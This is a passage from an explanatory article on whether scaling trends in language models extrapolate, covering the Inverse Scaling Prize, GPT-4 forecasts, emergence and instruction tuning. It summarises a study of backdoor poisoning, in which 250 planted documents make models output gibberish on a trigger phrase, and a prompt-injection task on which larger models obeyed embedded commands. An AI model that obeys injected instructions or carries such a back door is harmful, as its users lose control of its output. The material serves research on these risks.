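y = a + b s^(−c₀) × (1 + (s/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

Here y is a measure of performance, such as an error rate, and s is the quantity that grows (model size, data or compute). The constants a and b set the curve's limit and height, d is the location of the break, and f determines how gradual the break is. When s is far below d, the last factor is almost 1, leaving an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. When s is far above d, the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. If c₁ has the opposite sign to c₀ and is larger in magnitude, the trend reverses.

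A sharp break barely affects the data below it. With f = 0.1 and c₁ = 1, the last factor halves the part of y above its limit at twice the break size. At half the break size, it lowers that part by 0.01%, far too little for a researcher to notice. Even with one break, the formula has six constants, so measurements at three sizes cannot determine them.

Caballero and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to results at smaller scales and predicting results they had held back at larger ones. On a benchmark of scaling data, it extrapolated better than four older formulas on 69% of the vision tasks and 75% of the language tasks. For some tasks, they fitted it to results from seven sizes of GPT-3 and accurately predicted the performance of the eighth, which was more than ten times larger than any of the seven. This is evidence that extrapolation over a wide gap can work. On many other tasks,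 however, results varied so much between training runs that seven sizes were too few for an accurate prediction.

Caballero and colleagues also found a limit that better measurement didn't remove. They trained small models to add four-digit numbers, using more and more training examples, and the trend broke at about 415 examples. Even though they averaged each point over more than 1,000 training runs, they could predict the rest of the curve only if they had some points from 720 examples or more. With noise-free simulated data, they still needed points from at least 415 examples, where the trend broke. They conclude that there is currently no way to extrapolate past a sharp enough break if it lies far enough beyond the data.

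Hu, Pan and colleagues, in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), doubt that any simple formula can cover every task, since accuracy rises with scale on some tasks, levels off on others and falls on a few. They compared several ways of forecasting accuracy on 66 tasks, including the broken power law and an S-shaped logistic curve. Both formulas' errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new training runs of familiar models. The broken power law can take more shapes, but its ability to represent a break doesn't help if the data don't show where the break is, and it did worse than the logistic curve on six of ten standard tasks.

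Hu and colleagues trained a neural network on thousands of earlier accuracy curves, and its forecasts had an average error of 2.0 percentage points, against 3.6 for the logistic curve. Those forecasts depend on the new model behaving like some of the models behind the earlier curves. The network was also forecasting the later part of a training run from the first fifth, which is easier than predicting a large model's accuracy from small models.

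Most methods for fitting scaling laws return a single best curve, as *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out. A Bayesian method instead spreads probability over many possible continuations of the trend. This represents the uncertainty better, but the result depends on which continuations the researcher considered plausible beforehand.

### Endpoints at the floor or ceiling

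A measured endpoint can be almost as uninformative as a missing one. If the base and tuned models at 0.1 billion parameters both score at chance, the measured tuning effect will be close to zero whatever tuning did. Many scaling curves start with a flat stretch where models score at chance.

In the worked example, the researcher might find that the +1 at 0.1 billion parameters came from two models that scored at chance. She should then leave it out of the fit. A line through the other two points still gives 2 × 5 − 3 = 7, but the interval widens from ±3.0 to ±4.4, and she can't estimate curvature from two points.

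A ceiling, like the one on GSM8K, causes the same problem for the largest models. If the base model at 100 billion parameters already answers 97% of the questions correctly, a drop in the effect from +5 to +3 doesn't show that tuning has become less useful, because 3 points is the most it could gain. Finding out would require harder questions.

### Endpoints that differ in more than size

Sometimes the largest pair is available and scores in the middle of the range, but its developer tuned it differently, as with the flagship Qwen3 models. If the new recipe changes the effect by h, the effect measured at 100 billion parameters is D(2) + h. A result of +3 could mean that the original trend had flattened, or that it had continued to +7 and the new recipe had lowered the effect by 4 points.

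The researcher can estimate h by also applying the large model's new recipe to the 10-billion-parameter model. She subtracts the new recipe's effect at 10 billion from its effect at 100 billion, then adds the old recipe's effect at 10 billion. With three measurements in the sum, the standard error is √3 and the interval is ±3.4. This is wider than the ±2.0 from a clean measurement but much narrower than ±8.5. The method assumes that h is the same at both sizes.

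### Why endpoints go unmeasured

The obvious reason to leave the largest model size unmeasured is the compute needed to train it. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, ten times the parameters take a hundred times the compute. A researcher could therefore train a hundred models with 10 billion parameters using the compute needed for one with 100 billion. Extra measurements inside the range take much less compute, but they do little to narrow the forecast.

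Researchers can measure a tuning effect without pre-training a model if the developer has released both the base and tuned versions. They can't do this for closed models or for models whose base version was withheld, such as Qwen3-32B. The resulting gaps tend to fall at the upper end, among the models people use most, which is where readers most want to apply a trend. If a claim is about future models, its endpoint can't be measured yet because those models don't exist.

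### A flat trend from 0.6 to 13 billion parameters

A claim that something stays the same as models grow is also a trend, so it too has endpoints. A prominent example comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents in a model's training data to create a back door, which in this study was a phrase that makes the model produce gibberish. Earlier studies assumed the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to attack because they train on more text.

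Souly and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The paper's title gives no range of sizes, and Davies and Gal (2025), two of Souly's coauthors, announced that the attack works "regardless of model size or training data volume". Anthropic, whose researchers took part, wrote more cautiously that it is "unclear how far this trend will hold" as models get larger.

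That caveat matters because applying the result to the largest models whose size is public means extrapolating over a wider range than the study measured. The study's range, from 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, is a factor of 22, or 1.3 units on the logarithmic axis. Going from 13 billion to the 1.6 trillion parameters of those largest models adds another 2.1 units.

Souly and colleagues describe two effects that could cancel out and produce a flat trend. More clean text might dilute the poison, while larger models learn more from each example. If the trend is flat for this reason, it might not stay flat at some larger size. The researchers partly tested this by training the two smallest models on half and twice as much text, and the attack worked about as well. Dilution therefore seems weak, at least at those sizes. This result is more useful for extrapolation than a fifth model size between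 0.6 and 13 billion parameters would have been, because it tests a possible reason for the flat trend.

### What a modest extrapolation may claim

Science can't avoid extrapolation, and a rule against unmeasured endpoints would forbid any prediction about models that nobody has built. But how far a trend can be extended depends on the theory behind it. Astronomers can predict an eclipse a century from now because their theory of orbits rules out almost every other curve that would fit the past observations. Nobody has a theory like that for tuning effects, so extrapolations about them have to be shorter or less definite.

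In the worked example, the researcher could say that the effect grew from +1 to +5 between 0.1 and 10 billion parameters. If the trend is no more complicated than a parabola, she could add that the effect at 30 billion is about +6, give or take 4.3, and that the interval stays above zero up to about 60 billion. She can't tell from her data whether the effect is positive or negative at 100 billion. But she can say that for tuning to do harm there, the effect would have to fall by more than five points over the next tenfold increase in size, after rising by two points in each of the last two. She may think such a fall unlikely, and a reader who expects the trend to break can dispute that specific claim.

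How far a developer should rely on such a forecast also depends on what happens if it is wrong. A developer who assumes that 250 poisoned documents could compromise a much larger model may take some unnecessary precautions, but one who skips testing a 100-billion-parameter model because tuning helped the smaller ones may release a model that tuning has made worse.

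## What happened when trends were tested beyond their range

Researchers later checked some extrapolations by testing larger models. A few forecasts were accurate for a model that took thousands of times more compute than the models used to make the forecast. Other trends changed direction in a model only twice as large as any tested before.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Inverse scaling means that performance falls as models grow. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find examples, which they describe in *Inverse Scaling*. Contestants submitted 99 datasets, with plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes scored on them. The organisers then tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a quirk of GPT-3 would not be enough to win. Eleven tasks won prizes. People who checked a sample of questions from each task agreed with the intended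 answers at least 98% of the time, so faulty answer keys do not explain the larger models' lower scores. The largest model in the contest, DeepMind's Gopher, had 280 billion parameters.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave the same eleven tasks to Google's PaLM models, which have 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest has about twice as many parameters as Gopher and used 4.5 times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Performance kept falling with size on four tasks and rose on one. On the other six it was U-shaped, falling and then rising.

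| Task | What the model has to do | PaLM, 1B to 540B |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, mistakes included | U-shaped, ends below its start |
| Memo Trap | End a famous phrase with an unexpected word | U-shaped, ends below its start |
| NeQA | Answer a question that contains "not" | U-shaped, ends below its start |
| Modus Tollens | Accept the argument "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" | U-shaped, ends below its start |
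| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds and ignore its outcome | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | Round to a number of significant figures | U-shaped |
| Redefine | Use a new definition of a familiar symbol | Falls |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Falls |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that adds new information | Falls |
| Prompt Injection | Repeat text without obeying commands inside it | Falls |
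| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after examples that mostly share one answer | Rises |

McKenzie and colleagues replied that the term "U-shaped" can make the results look better than they were. The larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, and the largest scored below the smallest on Modus Tollens. Including the four tasks with falling trends, the 540-billion-parameter model did worse than the 1-billion one on eight of the eleven tasks. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The upturn matters for predicting how a still larger PaLM would score, but on Memo Trap and NeQA it was slight and appeared only in the largest model.

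The smallest and largest PaLM models differ in the amount of training text as well as in size. Wei and colleagues trained the smallest on 40 billion tokens, while the largest, judging by its compute, was trained on about 780 billion. Some of the difference between the two ends of each curve may therefore come from the amount of text.

Trends reversed on seven of the eleven tasks, but this doesn't show that most trends reverse, because the organisers had picked tasks on which performance fell over the model sizes then available. A random sample would mostly have contained rising trends, which may be more or less likely to reverse than falling ones.

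### The distractor account

Wei and colleagues suggest that many of these tasks contain an easier "distractor task" that a model can perform instead of the real one. In one NeQA question, the model has to complete "A beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon". A small model can't handle the question format and answers at random. A medium-sized model can identify a beagle as a dog but doesn't account for the "not", so it consistently gives the wrong answer, "dog". A large enough model handles the negation and answers "pigeon".

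A simple formula shows how steady improvement could produce this pattern. Let d be the share of questions on which a model recognises the ordinary association, and t the share of those on which it also notices the negation. On the remaining questions it guesses between two options, so its accuracy is

A = ½(1 − d) + dt = ½ + d(t − ½).

In an invented example, a small model with d = 0 scores 50%. With d = 0.8 and t = 0.1, the score falls to 18%, and with d = 1 and t = 0.9 it rises to 90%. Both abilities grow at each step, even when the score falls. A score well below chance can therefore be a sign of progress, because the model has to understand most of the question to get it wrong so reliably.

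Wei and colleagues call the explanation speculative and did not test it directly. They found that putting one solved example in the prompt turned all four falling trends into U-shaped or flat ones. This fits the explanation, because an example helps to identify the real task. However, McKenzie and colleagues found that examples lowered the scores of every model they tested on Sig Figs and of the larger Anthropic models on NeQA.

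The account is also hard to use for prediction, because it implies that a falling trend will reverse once models can do the real task, but not at what model size this will happen. McKenzie and colleagues find that it applies less well to tasks such as Memo Trap, where the instruction conflicts with a phrase the model has memorised. More training might teach a model when to ignore the phrase, or it might make the phrase harder to override.

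### Trends that turned for the worse

Performance on Prompt Injection shows the opposite shape, an inverted U. The prompt tells the model to repeat or capitalise each sentence and ignore any instructions inside it. The last sentence is a command, such as to list the Seven Dwarves. McKenzie and colleagues measured the loss on the correct output, so lower is better. The loss fell as training compute rose to about 10²¹ operations, then increased in every model family. Their explanation is that the smallest models couldn't copy the pattern, larger ones could, and still larger ones began to obey the embedded command.

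The rise in loss may overstate the change in behaviour, though, since loss also rises when a model assigns more probability to a wrong answer it already ranked first.

Some declines begin only above a certain model size. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, point out that NeQA scores in two of the contest's model families held steady or rose up to about 7 billion parameters, then fell in larger models. Depending on the range of sizes tested, a study of NeQA could find no harm from scale, clear harm or, given PaLM's slight upturn, the start of a recovery.

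Michaelov and Bergen also followed eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, through pre-training. On Resisting Correction, only the 12-billion-parameter model got worse as training continued, though it had been among the best. On NeQA, Sig Figs and Into the Unknown, they saw no clear pattern. When McKenzie and colleagues tested Anthropic models on those three tasks, scores began to fall during training only at 13 and 52 billion parameters, both larger than the largest Pythia model.

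### GPT-4's predicted and unpredicted scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two successful forecasts over much wider gaps. The first was of GPT-4's loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

to models trained in the same way with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Here C is training compute, and c is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began and reports that it was highly accurate, though without giving the size of the error.

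The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI used models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute and assumed that

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC⁻ᵏ,

where E is the average over problems, and α and k are positive constants. It registered its predictions before training ended. Leaving out the 15 hardest problems, it sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The predictions were close for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

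Taking the logarithm of the pass rate lets a forecaster distinguish a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts from one that succeeds once in 100, although both would fail almost every time in an ordinary test. But the method works only if every model in the fit solves each problem at least occasionally, so OpenAI restricted the formula to such problems. This excludes abilities that the small models lacked completely.

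In the same report, accuracy on a task called Hindsight Neglect fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. In this task, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet, such as one with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. That bet loses $46.70 on average, so taking it was a mistake even if the person happened to win. The prompt begins with ten solved examples in which good bets win and bad ones lose, so a model can easily learn the wrong rule and judge bets by their outcomes.

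This jump can't be attributed to size alone. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, and McKenzie and colleagues could not establish whether the version tested on this task had gone through RLHF. They also doubt that GPT-4 belongs in the same series as its predecessors, so it may have differed from those models in tuning, data and architecture as well as size. The PaLM results are cleaner evidence because the models are all base models from one family. They also showed a strong U-shape on Hindsight Neglect.

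McKenzie and colleagues later received results on five other prize tasks for GPT-4 and for an early version of it tuned with RLHF. Both models did well on Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra, so the good scores did not depend on RLHF. Both scored below chance on Memo Trap, where GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model.

In the published tests, more recent models have been less prone to these failures. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tests Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, which write out their reasoning before answering, on nine of the prize tasks. As the models reasoned for longer, their scores mostly stayed flat or improved, and on Resisting Correction all three improved. But the paper measures how scores change with reasoning length, and the developers have not published the models' sizes, so the results can't extend the PaLM curves or show whether the four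 falling trends would have turned upward with size alone.

### How many tasks follow a simple law

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at a less selective set of tasks. A downstream task is a test of what a model can do, as distinct from its next-token loss. They re-examined 46 such tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, checking whether the scores fitted

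y = a exp(cx) + b,

where y is the score and x measures how badly the model predicts held-out text. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, showed smooth and predictable improvement. On the other 28, scores fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend.

Lourie and colleagues tested how well one type of curve fitted the data, so that percentage isn't the success rate of forecasts. A task on which accuracy stays flat and then rises sharply counts among the 28, although an S-shaped curve might fit it well. As the previous section explained, a good fit doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. The result does show that a researcher can't assume a simple law holds for a new task without checking.

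The range of models tested affected whether a trend appeared. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, there was no apparent trend among the DataDecide models, but there was one among Gadre and colleagues' models. Lourie and colleagues attribute this to the narrower range of losses that the DataDecide models covered. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the trend changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' data but followed a clean scaling law in DataDecide's. The two groups had set up the test differently, including the number of answer choices.

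Even the choice of text for measuring loss can change which training dataset looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two datasets, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models looked better at a given loss. When they measured it on program code, the C4 models looked better, although the models and their CoQA scores were the same.

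*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports more encouraging results. The researchers fitted a power law to the benchmark accuracy of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ operations, then used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more. The average error was below 3 percentage points. They had excluded models that scored within 5 points of chance, because those scores were noisy and disturbed the fit. The forecast extended the range only modestly, since the fitted data already spanned a factor of 2,000 in compute.

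### Scaling laws from very small models

Developers could save a lot of compute if scaling laws held for models small enough to train in an hour. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws for next-token loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with 268 million. They found that whether the laws held at the larger size depended mostly on hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate.

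When the researchers tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, they could see no law. With 16 combinations the law was still unreliable, and with 64 it was visible but imprecise. It predicted the loss of the largest models accurately only with 256. The underlying law was the same each time, because the researchers always checked it against the best results from their full search.

Small models are harder to tune. Among randomly chosen settings, 7.9% brought a 4-million-parameter model within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model. The chance that at least one of four random choices comes that close is therefore about 28% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger. A brief search makes both models look worse than they are, but the effect is larger for the smaller one, which distorts the trend across model sizes.

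Thorough tuning did not make distant forecasts reliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times, using a separate sample of 128 training runs for each fit. The curves agreed near the data and drew apart further out. Their formula is

L(p, d) = ε + ζ/pᶥ + η/dᵏ,

where p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training data and the other symbols are constants. As p and d grow, the last two terms vanish and only ε, the irreducible error, remains. In small models those two terms are still large, so the data say little about ε, although it eventually determines the forecast.

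Lourie and colleagues found that an assumption about irreducible error, the error that remains however large a model gets, changed which of two network designs was predicted to do better at larger sizes. The designs differ in where they place normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a manageable range. A "post-norm" design places them after each block's output has been added to its input, and a "pre-norm" design places them before the block. Pre-norm scaled better across the tested sizes of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. When the researchers let each design have its own irreducible error, the fitted curves eventually crossed, and post-norm was predicted to do better at sizes beyond those tested. Pre-norm stayed ahead when they assumed the same irreducible error for both.

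The shared value is plausible if the irreducible error comes from the unpredictability of the text, which is the same for both designs. But results from the small models can't confirm that assumption. Lourie and colleagues recommend pre-norm mainly because it did better near the data and was easier to tune. They knew before they started that the field had reached the same conclusion by 2020, so the comparison is a weaker test of the method than a question with an unknown answer would have been.

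### When a change of prompt reverses the trend

Some apparent effects of size depend on how researchers ask the questions. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 problems, or 7.7%, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with 70 billion or more. Hakim suspected that the larger models were writing too much and that the extra text introduced errors.

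He reran those 115 problems on three small and four large models, with and without an instruction to answer briefly. Without the instruction, the small models answered 84.4% correctly and the large ones 40.2%. Adding it raised the large models to 66.5% and lowered the small ones by about 3 points, so the gap shrank from 44.2 to 14.8 points. On GSM8K and on MMLU-STEM, a set of science and math questions, the large models overtook the small ones. On BoolQ the gap widened slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 points.

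The experiment shows that the prompt caused part of the gap, since the models and problems stayed the same. It is less convincing as evidence that brevity was the reason. Hakim had chosen problems that the large models tended to get wrong, and his method always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so almost any change of wording might have corrected some of those errors. Testing a neutral rewording of the same length would have helped to separate the effect of brevity from the effect of changing the wording. The small models' scores fell only slightly, which somewhat favours brevity, because a disruptive change of prompt should have lowered them more.

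The two reversals also rest on only 13 problems from GSM8K and 11 from MMLU-STEM. Hakim calls the two-thirds reduction in the gap an upper bound because he picked large models that were especially prone to overthinking. Two of those four models, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, fall below his threshold for a large model.

*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) found that, among open models that process both images and text, smaller models beat larger ones in a minority of comparisons, especially on spatial reasoning across several images. When the researchers retested both models in 375 such cases with prompts to reason step by step, the smaller model's advantage disappeared in some cases and remained in others. Mixture-of-experts models appeared often among these cases, so in some of them the model with more total parameters may have had fewer active ones.

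Wei and colleagues had found a similar dependence on the prompt with PaLM. Adding worked examples with step-by-step reasoning to the prompt made performance on NeQA, Into the Unknown and Pattern Match Suppression improve with model size. A trend with size therefore depends on the prompt as well as the task, and a forecast for a larger model applies only if users will prompt it in much the same way.

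### Whether sudden abilities are real

On some tasks, models below a certain size score close to chance and larger ones do far better. Jason Wei and others described many such "emergent abilities" in 2022. If these jumps are real, results from small models may not predict what larger ones can do.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If models of four increasing sizes get each token right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, independently of the other tokens, they answer 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9% of the questions correctly. Accuracy per token grows steadily, but the score stays near zero and then climbs quickly. Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with smoother metrics and found mostly smooth curves. According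 to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they also allowed that some genuine jumps could exist.

Others think the argument explains too little. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes the claim that emergence "evaporates" under a different metric and notes that the demonstration covered three tasks in one model family. Du and colleagues found in 2024 that some abilities appear once a model's pre-training loss drops below a threshold, whether or not the metric is smooth. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) contrasts this result with Schaeffer's argument. Because loss is fairly predictable, such a threshold could help forecasters, but they can locate it only after some model has crossed it.

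*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models that were trained to add numbers, with only the random seed changed between runs, and then tested on longer sums. The models fell into distinct groups even when scored on a smooth measure, their loss on the worst-predicted token, so the split was not just a product of an all-or-nothing metric. If some runs at a given size acquire an ability and others don't, a plot with one run per size can show a jump whose position depends partly on the seed.

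The metric therefore accounts for some of the jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal mechanisms, reaches the same conclusion, citing sharp transitions in smooth metrics and in models' internal representations. But it describes these transitions as happening during single training runs, and a sudden change during one model's training doesn't by itself imply a jump between finished models of different sizes.

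A smooth metric is useful to a forecaster only if it helps predict the outcome that matters. OpenAI's logarithm of the pass rate met this condition because it converts directly back to the pass rate, which measures how often the model writes working programs. The probability a model gives to the right option in a multiple-choice test is harder to use, since it requires a fixed set of answers. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) adds that such a measure may not track the performance people care about.

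### Which quantities have extrapolated well

The table compares how far beyond the available models each test went. Unlike the other rows, the last one records whether a trend kept its direction. Nobody had published a numerical forecast for that trend.

| Quantity | Distance to the target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss on code | 10,000 times the compute | Accurate |
| GPT-4's pass rate on selected coding problems | 1,000 times the compute | Close, except on the easiest group |
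| Loss of thoroughly tuned small models | 8 times the parameters | Accurate |
| Accuracy on standard benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times the compute | Average error below 3 points |
| Direction of the trend on eleven prize tasks | 4.5 times the compute | Changed on seven |

Extrapolated trends have held up best by far for next-token loss. Training lowers this loss directly, and it is averaged over so many tokens that sudden changes in particular abilities have little effect on it. Such changes can affect accuracy on a single task much more, and on the prize tasks accuracy changed direction over a much shorter distance than the one OpenAI's loss forecast covered. Whether a trend holds beyond its tested range therefore seems to depend more on what is measured than on how far the trend is extended.

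Even the successful forecasts have limits. OpenAI chose which of its forecasts to publish, and it had trained the smaller models in the same way as GPT-4, which outside researchers usually can't do. Most successful forecasts of accuracy have also been for easier tests. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* notes that earlier methods had not been tried on graduate-level science or olympiad programming.

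None of these forecasts was for the effect of tuning. If a researcher forecast the accuracy of a base model and of its tuned version, each with a typical error of 3 points, and the errors were independent, the error in the difference would be about 4 points, enough to obscure whether a modest effect was positive or negative. The errors might partly cancel because the models share their pre-training, but finding out how much would require comparing base and tuned versions of the same model at several sizes.

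## How the effect of instruction tuning changes with model size

Studies comparing base and instruction-tuned models of the same family at different sizes seem to conflict. In an early Google study, tuning harmed every model with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped the larger ones. Two years later, a group led by the Allen Institute for AI found that tuning helped small models more than large ones, and that the largest tuned model did slightly worse than its base version on some tests.

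### Interaction and sign reversal

Statisticians say that tuning and size interact when the tuning effect D(s) differs between sizes. For two sizes, the interaction is

I = D(large) − D(small).

Suppose that tuning lowers the score of a 1-billion-parameter model by 4 points and raises that of a 70-billion-parameter model by 6. The interaction, which is the difference between these effects, is 6 − (−4) = 10 points. The average effect is +1, which is far from the effect on either model. The average also depends on which models are in the study. Adding a second small model that loses 4 points would lower it to −0.7, even though the effects on the original two models are the same.

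Suppose instruction tuning changes accuracy by −4 points in a small model and +6 in a large one. The interaction is 10 points and the effect reverses sign, so a developer who wanted higher scores would tune only the large model. If the effects were +2 and +12, the interaction would still be 10 points, but only the magnitude of the effect would change with size, and she would tune both models. She can't distinguish these cases from the size of the interaction alone, so she needs to see both effects. A sign reversal also appears in factual sycophancy, which the next section covers.

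### What a change of scale can alter

Whether the magnitude of an effect changes with model size can depend on the units. Researchers often convert accuracy to log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. Suppose tuning raises a small model's accuracy from 50% to 60% and a large model's from 80% to 90%. Both gain 10 points, so the effect on accuracy is the same at both sizes. But the small model's odds go from 1 to 1.5 and the large model's from 4 to 9. In log-odds, the effects are 0.41 and 0.81, so the large model appears to gain twice as much.

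The conversion can also remove an interaction. If the large model rises from 90% to 93.1%, it gains far fewer percentage points than the small one, but tuning multiplies the odds by 1.5 for both models.

The effect of instruction tuning has the same sign whether it is measured in accuracy or in log-odds. Log-odds always rise with accuracy, so the model with the higher accuracy also has the higher log-odds. The same is true of any strictly increasing function of accuracy. If the effect changes sign between two model sizes when measured in accuracy, it therefore also changes sign in log-odds.

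This holds only if the researcher converts the summary score after averaging. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 on each of two questions, and the tuned model gives it 0.9 on one and 0.2 on the other. The average probability rises from 0.50 to 0.55. But if she takes the logarithm for each question before averaging, the average falls from −0.69 to −0.86, because the logarithm drops steeply at low probabilities. Tuning could then appear to help on one measure and harm on the other. The same can happen when she converts the scores of several tests before averaging them.

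### Testing for a sign reversal

Two effects with opposite signs may differ only by chance. *Testing for Qualitative Interactions between Treatment Effects and Patient Subsets* (Gail and Simon, 1985) presents a test for this, intended for clinical trials, where a treatment may help some groups of patients and harm others. Here, the groups are model sizes.

The researcher divides each estimated effect by its standard error and squares the result. She adds up the squares separately for the positive effects (Q⁺) and the negative effects (Q⁻). If the smaller sum exceeds a critical value, she rejects the hypothesis that the true effects all have the same sign. At the 5% level, the critical value is 2.71 for two model sizes, 4.23 for three, 5.43 for four and 6.50 for five.

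With effects of −4 and +6 points and standard errors of 2 points, Q⁻ is 4 and Q⁺ is 9. The smaller sum exceeds 2.71, which is evidence of a sign reversal. With standard errors of 3 points, Q⁻ falls to 1.8, below the threshold. An ordinary interaction test is still significant, because the 10-point difference between the effects is 2.4 times its standard error of 4.2. The researcher could then say that the effect grows with size, but not that tuning harms the small model.

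The test assumes that the errors at different sizes are independent. When models answer the same questions, the choice of questions affects all their results, so their errors are partly correlated. Researchers would have to account for this, for example by resampling the questions. A failure to reject doesn't show that all the effects have the same sign, since the study may be too small to detect opposite signs.

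### FLAN and the harm to smaller models

In the Google study, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions and tuned LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter base model, on them. They named the result FLAN. To test it on new tasks, they left whole types of task out of the tuning data. For example, a model tested on translation was tuned on no translation datasets.

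"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" compares the effect of instruction tuning on models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Each model was tuned on about 40 tasks and tested on three types of task left out of the tuning: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, answering factual questions from memory, and commonsense reasoning. Tuning substantially raised the average score on the held-out tasks for the two largest models and lowered it for the other three.

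The effect of instruction tuning therefore changes from negative to positive somewhere between 8 and 68 billion parameters, but the group tested no models between those sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) describes the finding as instruction tuning working only at 68 billion parameters or more. However, 68 billion is just the smallest tested size at which it worked, and the change could occur at 10 billion.

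An average over held-out tasks can also hide differences between them. Even at 137 billion parameters, FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks phrased as unfinished sentences. Wei and colleagues suggest that instructions are largely redundant for such tasks, because the base model learned to finish sentences in pre-training.

### The capacity explanation

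Wei and colleagues offered a possible explanation for the harm to smaller models. Learning roughly 40 tasks might use up a small model's capacity, leaving it worse at other tasks. A large model would have room to learn both the tasks and the general skill of following instructions.

If tuning harms small models because the tuning tasks fill their capacity, tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on fewer tasks should reduce the harm, and tuning on many more should raise the size at which tuning starts to help. Small models should also do well on the tasks in the tuning data while getting worse at new ones. A rival explanation is that tuning makes models forget skills whether or not they have spare capacity. If so, the harm should grow with the length of tuning even when there are few tasks, and mixing some pre-training text into the tuning data should reduce it. Wei and colleagues tuned every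 model for 30,000 steps at the same learning rate, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, came closer to a direct test. They tuned five sizes of Google's T5 model on between 8 and 1,873 tasks, then tested them on MMLU, a 57-subject multiple-choice exam that was not in the tuning data. At every size except the smallest, scores kept rising up to the full collection. The second-smallest model has 250 million parameters, according to the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023). If a model that small can keep learning from more than 1,800 tasks, it is hard to see how 40 tasks could use up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters.

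Longpre and colleagues did find some competition for capacity. Scores on tasks in the tuning data peaked at around 200 tuning tasks and then declined, though less in the larger models. Their experiment measured the benefit of adding tasks, not the difference from the base model, so a model could improve with every added task and still score below its base version. Other results for T5 make that unlikely here.

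### Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM

In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022), Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google repeated the comparison with far more tuning data. They tuned five sizes of T5 and three sizes of PaLM on 1,836 tasks, and every model improved. Averaged over several tests of knowledge and reasoning, the gain for T5 rose from about 6 points at 80 million parameters to about 27 at 11 billion. For PaLM, the gain shrank from about 16 points at 8 billion parameters to 10 at 62 billion and 9 at 540 billion.

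The interaction therefore has opposite signs in the two families, although both had the same tuning data. To see how this can happen, rearrange its definition:

I = [Y_tuned(large) − Y_tuned(small)] − [Y_base(large) − Y_base(small)].

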